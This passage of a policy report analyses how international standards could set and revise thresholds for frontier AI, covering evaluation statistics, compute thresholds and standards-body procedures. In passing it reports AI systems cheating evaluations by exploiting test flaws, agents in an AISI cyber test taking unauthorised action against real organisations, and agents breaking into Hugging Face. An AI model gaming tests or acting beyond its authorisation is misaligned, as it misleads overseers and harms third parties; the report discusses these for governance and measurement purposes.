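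The companies also set different thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. Google has separate levels for these cases, a lower one for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and a higher one for AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost.

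Security requirements depend on these levels. Both companies use a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which a higher number means the model's weights are protected against better-equipped thieves. Google recommends security level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated AI research, while Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for either. The standards body would have to decide whether faster AI progress alone justifies the more expensive protection.

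European rules leave these choices open. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to write their own "systemic risk tiers". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, rest on model capabilities and exist before the developer makes its decision, but that each developer chooses how much risk to accept. METR (2025) wrote a model framework from the Code's requirements, covering cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so companies at least have a common list of risks.

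Setting tiers in advance stops a company from moving a threshold when a profitable model exceeds it, but the company can still choose a lenient threshold at the start. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes the Code as also requiring signatories to explain how their thresholds guide decisions, which gives a regulator an explanation to question. Even so, two developers could get the same test results, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code. An international standard that copied this approach would make companies' procedures more alike without making their models equally safe.

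### Judging the remaining risk

Anthropic's policy most clearly separates what a company will do alone from what it would do only alongside others. For each threshold, one column lists the company's own plans and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models. These protections include software that screens requests and answers, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls. For the industry, it recommends stricter measures, with safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably and security at roughly RAND level 4. Anthropic will not promise to meet the industry recommendations alone, because it fears less careful companies would then set the pace.

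A common standard could close this gap by binding the competitors too. Google similarly writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the entire field applies them.

Competitors also affect how companies judge the remaining risk. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This can be correct for a single release, but two companies could each use the other's weak safeguards to justify their own, and the total risk would stay high even though neither adds much to it. Anthropic allows the same argument under tighter conditions. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must analyse its competitors' models and safeguards, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

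An international standard could reject the argument when the rival model comes from a member state, because the better remedy is to make the rival's developer improve its safeguards. The argument would still have some force when the rival model comes from a non-member state.

According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the EU Code requires developers to include a safety margin that reflects gaps in their tests and the chance that users will get around safeguards. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Recording those conditions is especially useful to a regulator, who can check later whether they have arisen.

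Much of this judgement still relies on verbal estimates of likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an argument about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It claims that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate one form of catastrophic harm. Breaking the argument into separate claims lets a reviewer dispute one without rejecting the rest. But one reviewer may take "somewhat likely" to mean 55 percent and another 80 percent. The standards body could assign a range of probabilities to each phrase, as the UN's climate panel does.

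The decision to stop is no more standardised. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve company policies. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its latest model. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, while Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release. Johnson quotes chief executive Dario Amodei saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." The company showed it was willing to wait, but a rival or a regulator could not use Anthropic's own satisfaction as a test for other models.

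### A worked example with ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a test that fits the hospital attack fairly well. In the test, called "The Last Ones", a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI describes its April 2026 tests of Anthropic's model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's estimate that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, and its finding that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10.

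Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that finishes at least half of its runs. The April version seems to fall below the threshold and the May version above it, but ten runs are so few that chance alone could produce either result. A model that finishes exactly half of its runs in the long term would finish 3 or fewer of 10 runs about 17 percent of the time, and 6 or more about 38 percent of the time.

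A confidence interval gives the range of long-term success rates that fit the results reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11 to 60 percent. With 6 successes it gives 0.57 ± 0.26, or about 31 to 83 percent. Both intervals contain the 50 percent threshold, so the tests do not establish whether either version crosses it.

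More runs would narrow the intervals. If each version kept its success rate over 100 runs, the intervals would be about 22 to 40 percent and 50 to 69 percent, and even then the lower end of the second would be above the threshold by only a fraction of a percentage point. Long simulated attacks are expensive, so a standard should state how many runs a developer needs and let the developer stop early when the result is obvious.

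When the result stays uncertain, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. If developers must apply safeguards unless they can show that a model is below the threshold, both versions need them, but if the regulator must first show that a model is above it, neither does. OpenAI leans towards the first rule, as it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Such uncertainty is common. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the available biology tests can neither exclude a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic also wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and more subjective. For severe harms, developers should carry the burden, since they have the model and can pay for more tests.

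The number of complete runs can also change quickly. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model with a 96.3 percent chance of completing each step would finish about 3 runs in 10, and one with a 98.4 percent chance would finish about 6 in 10. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the number of complete runs. A standard should therefore also require testers to record how far the unfinished runs got, which would give earlier warning than the complete runs alone.

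AISI pointed out that the improvement came without a new model release. Tests required only for new products would have missed it. Google checks its models for significant changes after each round of post-training (the later training that refines a model's behaviour), and an international standard could require similar checks.

The test also measures something narrower than the threat. The networks in AISI's tests are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* adds that there were no active defenders or security monitoring. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's second cyber tier is to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and even 10 successes out of 10 on AISI's test would not show that it could do this. Google's cyber level depends on additional expected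 harm, which would have to be estimated separately. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, though Anthropic covers cyberattacks in the separate framework it wrote for California's law. The same test result could therefore lead to different duties at each company.

### Why the standard must fix the scoring rules

Even with enough runs, the developer and the regulator must agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

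Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, which gives the lowest estimate, leave it out, or count it as a success, which gives the highest. If a standard set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the same model on the same tasks could fall well below or far above it, depending on that choice.

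There are reasons for each way of scoring cheating. A model that finds the answer in the scoring software has not shown that it can do a week of engineering, but the ability to get around the rules also worries safety researchers. The body should choose one method for the threshold before anyone runs the test, and require developers to publish the result under the others. It should also treat frequent cheating as a separate warning, whatever the model's time horizon.

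Refusals cause a similar problem. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a capability test may show only that the model refuses, not whether it could do the task. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This may overstate the model's ability. Counting refusals as failures would be more dangerous, because a model that usually refuses would look harmless until someone found a way to stop it refusing.

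Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that each company has to say what it decided and why. She does not want regulators to prescribe the choices themselves. Her approach would work well for disputed concepts such as harmful manipulation, but it is too loose for tests that trigger duties in several countries. A state could not rely on another state's result without knowing that both had counted refusals and cheating in the same way.

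Hardly any agreed methods exist yet for testing what AI models can do. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examined the federal rules that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 and found that even cyber and CBRN abilities lack agreed evaluation methods. It also noted that the proposal does not define "severe risk", although the proposed tests and liability rules depend on that term. OpenAI's framework gives figures for severe harm, which the company could have offered to legislators as a starting point. The standards body would need to write definitions and test methods before it made any threshold binding.

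### Whether ability predicts harm

All of this assumes that a model's abilities help predict the harm people will do with it. The clearest evidence against that assumption is a randomised biology trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

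Written questions test knowledge, but success in a laboratory also depends on steady hands, patience and noticing when something has gone wrong. A threshold based on such questions could therefore trigger safeguards for a danger that is still small. Those safeguards can hinder legitimate work, since filters that block would-be attackers also block some students and vaccine researchers.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The percentages represent only about four people who finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025. It did not measure how much newer models would help novices, or how much any model would help trained scientists, the people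 Anthropic and OpenAI have in mind in their higher thresholds.

A model's abilities can lead to harm much more directly in computing. An attacker needs no laboratory, and a model with the right access can carry out every step itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Cyber thresholds can therefore rely more on tests of the model alone, as long as the tests include the defences that real targets have.

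For biology, the body could use trials like Hong and colleagues' to calibrate cheaper tests. If novices gain nothing from models with a certain score on a written test, the body can raise the score at which it requires safeguards. Such trials take months, so they cannot come before every release, and developers would still need a provisional threshold in the meantime. That threshold should be cautious, because a regulator can lift an unnecessary filter when better evidence arrives, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are stolen.

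## How fast coverage rules go out of date and how they can be revised

A threshold on training compute or test scores reflects what models could do when it was set. It becomes less accurate as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute, as the tests become too easy for leading models, and as new risks appear that the rules don't cover.

### When the same ability takes less compute

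Suppose that a class of models needing special rules takes C₀ operations to train today, and that better algorithms and data divide this amount by g every year. After t years, the same ability takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

The models fall below a threshold of C₁ operations when C(t) equals C₁. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(C₀/C₁) ÷ ln(g)

A class that needs 10^26 FLOP today is at ten times the EU's threshold. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, the class drops below the threshold after ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.303 ÷ 1.099 = 2.1 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 6, this takes 1.3 years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would delay this by only another 2.1 or 1.3 years, respectively.

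Researchers disagree widely about g. In their 2023 proposal, Ho and colleagues cited work suggesting that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which makes g about 3.2. A different group, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted a statistical model to over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and reached a similar figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

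Studies of newer models tend to give higher estimates of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability increases with compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Its two ways of averaging the results give 16× and 60× per year, though the author expects about 20× for the following year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews the published estimates and adds the author's own guess.

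| Source | g, with range | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 years (1.4 to 3.9 years) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

The ranges are wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. A few models can therefore distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that comparison over a year would give a g of 5^12, or about 244 million, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier.

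A single value of g may also describe progress poorly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without important innovations. Most of these helped only a little. The largest gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and this gain grew with compute. If that holds generally, estimates from the largest models overstate how much a developer with less compute can save, and models would take longer to drop below the threshold than the table suggests. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, far below any legal threshold, and did not test better training data, which may account for much of recent progress.

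Falling compute requirements matter more for models behind the frontier than for those at it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Well below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. A compute threshold is therefore fairly good at catching the first model with a dangerous ability but poor at catching later models that need less compute to reach it.

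A training compute threshold can also miss leading models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, using reasoning techniques that can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. A threshold between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to take more compute than GPT-5, so the case does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

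Using more computing power when a model is running can have the same effect. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), this reduces the training compute needed for an ability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. At g = 3, progress alone would take more than four years to save that much training compute.

### When models outgrow the tests

A threshold based on test scores avoids the compute problem, but only while the test can still separate one leading model from another. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the relationship with this formula:

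score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a gain of two units of ability raises the score from 50 to 88 percent. For a model already scoring 95 percent, the same gain raises the score only to 99 percent, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. At that point the test has saturated and can no longer show how far a model is above the threshold.

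Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated about 14 months after launching it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent at launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026.

The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The change was part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If a treaty had named the original set, regulators would have needed permission to correct the test as well as to replace it.

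METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete, so it has no maximum score. But measuring a long time horizon requires long tasks, and in May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR could therefore not yet reliably determine which models had reached a legal threshold of, for example, 40 hours.

International standards could easily take longer to write than these tests take to saturate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Suppose a committee starts work when leading models can do one-hour tasks and finishes three years later. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models will be able to do tasks of about 35 hours by the time the standard appears. If it doubles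 every four months, they will be able to do tasks of 512 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since either trend could slow down or speed up.

The body could express the threshold on a combined scale like that of Ho, Denain and colleagues, then replace saturated tests without renegotiating the level of ability that triggers a duty. This would suit a coverage rule better than a rule about one particular danger, because a single number for general ability can hide the fact that a model is unusually good at biology but mediocre at most tasks.

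### When no clause covers the risk

A rule can miss a new kind of danger even if its numbers are kept up to date. Automated AI research is the clearest current example. Singer and colleagues expect that California will have to deal with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over AI research completely and may speed up its own progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a US federal bill from June 2026 that would require reports about unreleased models that prove able, without prompting, to speed up or automate advanced AI development.

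Automated research would also undermine the ageing formula, which assumes that g stays constant. Tadepalli modelled whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no additional chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations with inputs drawn from published evidence. Tadepalli does not treat that share as a probability, because the data are too poor. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. The body therefore has a strong reason to require developers to report confidential efficiency figures. It would need these figures to set thresholds, and could also use them to detect an acceleration early.

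### Lowering and raising a threshold

Revising a rule can mean loosening it. Belfield wanted the compute threshold to rise over time so that it would continue to cover only a few frontier systems. If the threshold stays fixed, the workload grows quickly as more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, or 81 with a threshold of 10^26.

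*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for lowering the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. The argument for raising it is also sound, because the two arguments concern different uses of the threshold. If models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless, the body should raise it and spend its time elsewhere. If those models can help someone make a biological weapon, they remain dangerous however many similar models appear.

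If the body set separate thresholds for registration and testing, it could raise the testing threshold when results show that a class of models poses little risk, and base the registration threshold on the least compute that has produced a dangerous ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly suggests using capability evaluations to adjust a compute threshold over time.

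The registration threshold also needs a margin for the progress that will happen before the next revision. If T is the number of years until then, the threshold should be no higher than:

C₀ ÷ g^T

Suppose the least compute used to train any known dangerous model was 10^26 FLOP. With yearly revisions and g = 6, the threshold should be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With revisions every three years, it should be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than five times the level that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A body that revised its threshold this slowly would have to register a large share of ordinary general-purpose models or accept that some dangerous ones would go unregistered.

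Lowering the threshold cannot work forever. *The Closing Window* points out that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, or even on one consumer chip. Long before then, the body would have to rely more on designation, checks on open-weight models and defences against misuse.

### Ways to revise the rules

The most direct remedy is to let an authority change the thresholds. According to the text of the AI Act on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and may add benchmarks and indicators. It does this through delegated acts, which change limited parts of a law without a new legislative process. Possible reasons given in the Act include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but more efficient hardware puts more models above it and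 creates pressure to raise it.

The European Commission might not use this power. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's July text left the threshold unchanged.

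An international version would also raise a problem of consent, because a government might join when the rules cover two foreign companies and later find that a lower threshold covers its own national champion. Member states could limit this risk by letting a technical committee move the threshold within a fixed range, such as a factor of ten in either direction, and reserving larger changes for themselves. A narrower range would give governments more control, but the committee would reach its limit sooner. At g = 6, it would reach a factor-of-ten limit in only 1.3 years.

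A relative threshold would move automatically. For example, the rules could cover every model that took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it releases older models quickly because the threshold rises while the compute needed for their abilities falls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If h is that growth rate, an ability that first appears in the largest model drops out of coverage after:

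t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g × h)

With h = 5, this takes about ten months at g = 3 and eight months at g = 6. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier abilities will become widely available in less than a year, so the rules could stop covering a dangerous ability at about the time many more people gain access to it. Developers would also struggle to plan, because a competitor's unannounced training run could change their legal duties. A relative threshold is reasonable for deciding which models should get the most thorough tests, but it should not be the only coverage rule.

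Another option is to separate lasting duties from technical details. The main agreement could require developers to look for and reduce severe risks, while an annex lists the current tests, scores and compute figures. The body could then replace a saturated benchmark without reopening the agreement. The general duty would also cover dangers the annex does not yet mention.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide developers sharply into groups. A general duty fits the risk better, but it is vague, so a small company may not know what it has to do, and regulators in two countries may interpret it differently. Penalties should therefore usually depend on the annex. A developer that ignores an obvious new danger is a harder case, but it could first receive a formal warning that explains what it must fix.

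Fixed review dates prevent the body from putting off the question indefinitely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric which works today may not work as well a year from now, which supports reviewing the technical annex at least once a year. Each review takes up experts' time, gives companies and governments another chance to lobby for weaker rules, and can end without a decision. Publishing the evidence and the reasons for keeping an old number would at least make inaction harder to hide.

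An expiry clause is stronger because a rule ends unless members renew it. This protects states and companies from obsolete requirements, but a deadlocked body would lose its rules without a vote to remove them. A company that dislikes a safeguard could encourage the deadlock. Letting exemptions expire while duties continue would be safer. For instance, if the body exempts models below a certain level of compute from testing, the exemption should end unless the body regularly confirms that those models still cannot do serious harm.

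Governments can also agree in advance what they will do if a specified event occurs. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds now for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, governments would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Governments may accept such a condition more readily than an immediate restriction, because it restricts them little if the danger never arises. Agreeing on a measurement is difficult, particularly when companies hold most of the information.

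A sudden rise in the pace of progress could be one such condition. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months under realistic conditions. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. An alarm should therefore trigger an urgent review rather than automatically tighten the rules for every developer.

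All these remedies make duties less predictable. A company may reserve chips, begin a run that takes months, and find halfway through that a new threshold covers the model. The body could give notice and apply lower thresholds only to runs that start after the notice period. With six months' notice and g = 6, developers could reach the same ability with about 2.4 times less compute by the time the new threshold applied. The safety margin calculation should therefore include notice periods in T, and the body should keep its power to designate an especially dangerous model immediately.

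## Who writes the standards and how they are adopted

Before a standards body can revise its thresholds quickly, its members must agree on who drafts a text, who votes on it and when it takes effect. The general standards organisations ISO and IEC, the aviation body ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have tested procedures for this. None of these procedures was designed for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

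### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are not part of the government, such as the American member, which is a private non-profit organisation.

A project begins with a proposal, and the national bodies have about 12 weeks to vote on it. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and enough of them, usually four or five, promise to send experts. The experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the outcome, then write a draft. The committee circulates the draft for comment and revises it until there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a substantial issue.

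All national bodies then vote on the draft, again for 12 weeks. At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. For example, if only participating members vote and they split 22 to 8, 73 percent are in favour, but the draft fails because 27 percent are against. If the experts make technical changes after this vote, a final eight-week vote follows with the same two conditions.

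ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years. The three votes and the shortest normal comment period add up to 40 weeks, so most of the time goes to writing the text and settling disagreements. A better first draft would therefore save more time than shorter ballots.

SC 42 has a draft standard for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which was before the committee at its April 2026 plenary in Singapore. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* indicates that the host country had an interest in the subject. A plenary can settle disputes about a draft, but the draft becomes an international standard only if the national bodies approve it in a separate vote.

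In a faster route, an approved outside organisation submits a finished specification, which then goes almost directly to the national vote. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, used this route for a format that lists a program's components, and the format became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. The foundation now also hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. If Appia's specifications took the same route, companies would have helped to write the text before national bodies first voted on it.

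### Aviation: adopt, then declare differences

ICAO's procedure comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944. Article 37 commits member states to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable and gives ICAO the task of adopting standards. Expert panels draft the standards, a technical commission reviews them, and all member states have about three months to comment.

The final vote belongs to the Council, a group of states that the full membership elects every three years. Under Article 90, an annex containing standards needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council. It then takes effect within three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. The Council had 36 seats at the 2025 election, and ICAO has 193 members, so 24 governments can bring a standard into effect for every member unless at least 97 register disapproval.

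A state may depart from a standard it cannot or will not follow, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells the other members. It also audits how well states apply the standards.

A new standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption, and airlines may then need more time to prepare. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council adopted a standard for tracking aircraft in November 2015, but it did not apply until November 2018. Changes to AI testing would rarely require work on the scale of fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft, so the delay between adoption and application could be much shorter.

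### Shipping: silence counts as consent

Amendments to SOLAS, IMO's main safety treaty, used to take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted them. Many governments never acted, so several amendments from the 1960s and early 1970s never took effect. The 1974 version of the treaty introduced tacit acceptance, under which amendments to most technical rules take effect unless enough governments object.

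A government's proposed amendment now circulates for at least six months. IMO's safety committee, in which every party to the treaty may vote, can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Governments then have at least one year, and normally two, to object. Unless enough of them object to block it, the amendment takes effect six months later. The shortest time from proposal to effect is therefore 6 + 12 + 6 = 24 months, and the normal time is at least 36.

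An amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Otherwise it takes effect for all parties except those that objected. The tonnage rule prevents many small states from imposing costs on the few that own most of the ships.

An AI body could use computing power in place of tonnage, but the United States alone has most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If countries with half of that power could block a standard, one government would have a veto. Raising the threshold to 80 percent would remove the veto, but the United States could still exempt itself from a standard by objecting.

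| Body | Who votes | What adoption requires | How a state can stay out | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | It does not write the standard into law | About three years to publication |
| ICAO | The Council | Two-thirds of the Council, without disapproval from a majority of members | It notifies a difference | About two years to adoption, then at least a few months |
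| IMO (SOLAS) | Parties to the treaty | Two-thirds of those present and voting, without objections from more than a third of parties or half of world tonnage | It objects in time | Two to three years or more from proposal to effect |

ICAO's procedure suits frontier AI best. A small council can decide quickly, the other members keep a collective veto, and a government that departs from a standard must do so openly. But an opt-out does more damage in AI than in aviation. If one of ICAO's smaller members departs from a standard, most of the world's flights still follow it, whereas an American departure could exempt most frontier developers. The body would therefore need to make a short list of core duties, such as reporting serious incidents, binding on every member, and let members depart from other standards if they give notice. Some states might then refuse to join.

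### The technical work before the vote

Test methods have to be tried out before they become standards, because a vote cannot make a bad test reliable. Much of this work falls to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

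In July 2025, the network published a joint exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. AISI said the aim was to improve the test methods. In July 2026, members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference and completed their first document on best practice, about two years after the network began. ICAO takes about as long to adopt a standard, even though the network had only ten cooperative institutes and was writing non-binding advice. However, the institutes also had to develop much of the underlying science.

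Joint tests can help settle how much compute an agent may use during a test, as well as how to score cheating and refusals. AISI found in 2026 that raising the compute limit changes an agent's measured ability. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 tasks, and it completes 35 with a low limit and 55 with a high one. If the legal threshold were 50, the model would need extra safeguards in only one of the two countries. A draft standard therefore has to fix the limit. OpenAI's list of what an evaluator should disclose also includes the exact system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked the results.

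The institutes can test open-weight models without permission. AISI and its American counterpart, for example, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed models from the United States. To test closed models, the institutes need permission from the developer and sometimes, in practice, from its government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this access still depends on voluntary agreements. An international standard would be hard to maintain if the people who test its methods could lose access to the models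 at any time.

On 12 October 2026 AISI set out what it thinks the next standards should cover. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, also describes the guidance as addressing gaps during training and evaluation. AISI wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to make the practices compulsory.

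During one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and then changed its security. Standards for safe testing would therefore have to apply to government institutes as well as developers.

Starting with voluntary practice lets testers discard a failed method without amending a law. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate, since they are not helping to write rules that could be used to penalize them. But companies can ignore a voluntary practice, and even a good one may never become a rule.

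### OpenAI's proposal for US-led standards

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began calling for an international forum in the summer of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted the forum to set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and share AI technology with countries and companies that follow the rules.

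The company published a more specific plan on 21 September. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which the United States would lead the work with other countries, building on their AI safety institutes. The work would run through national industry bodies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The standards would apply to frontier models, which the participants would identify with capability benchmarks.

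OpenAI wants common measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research inside a company. It also wants rules on human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. Finally, under its plan, developers would classify, track and report incidents on a shared severity scale.

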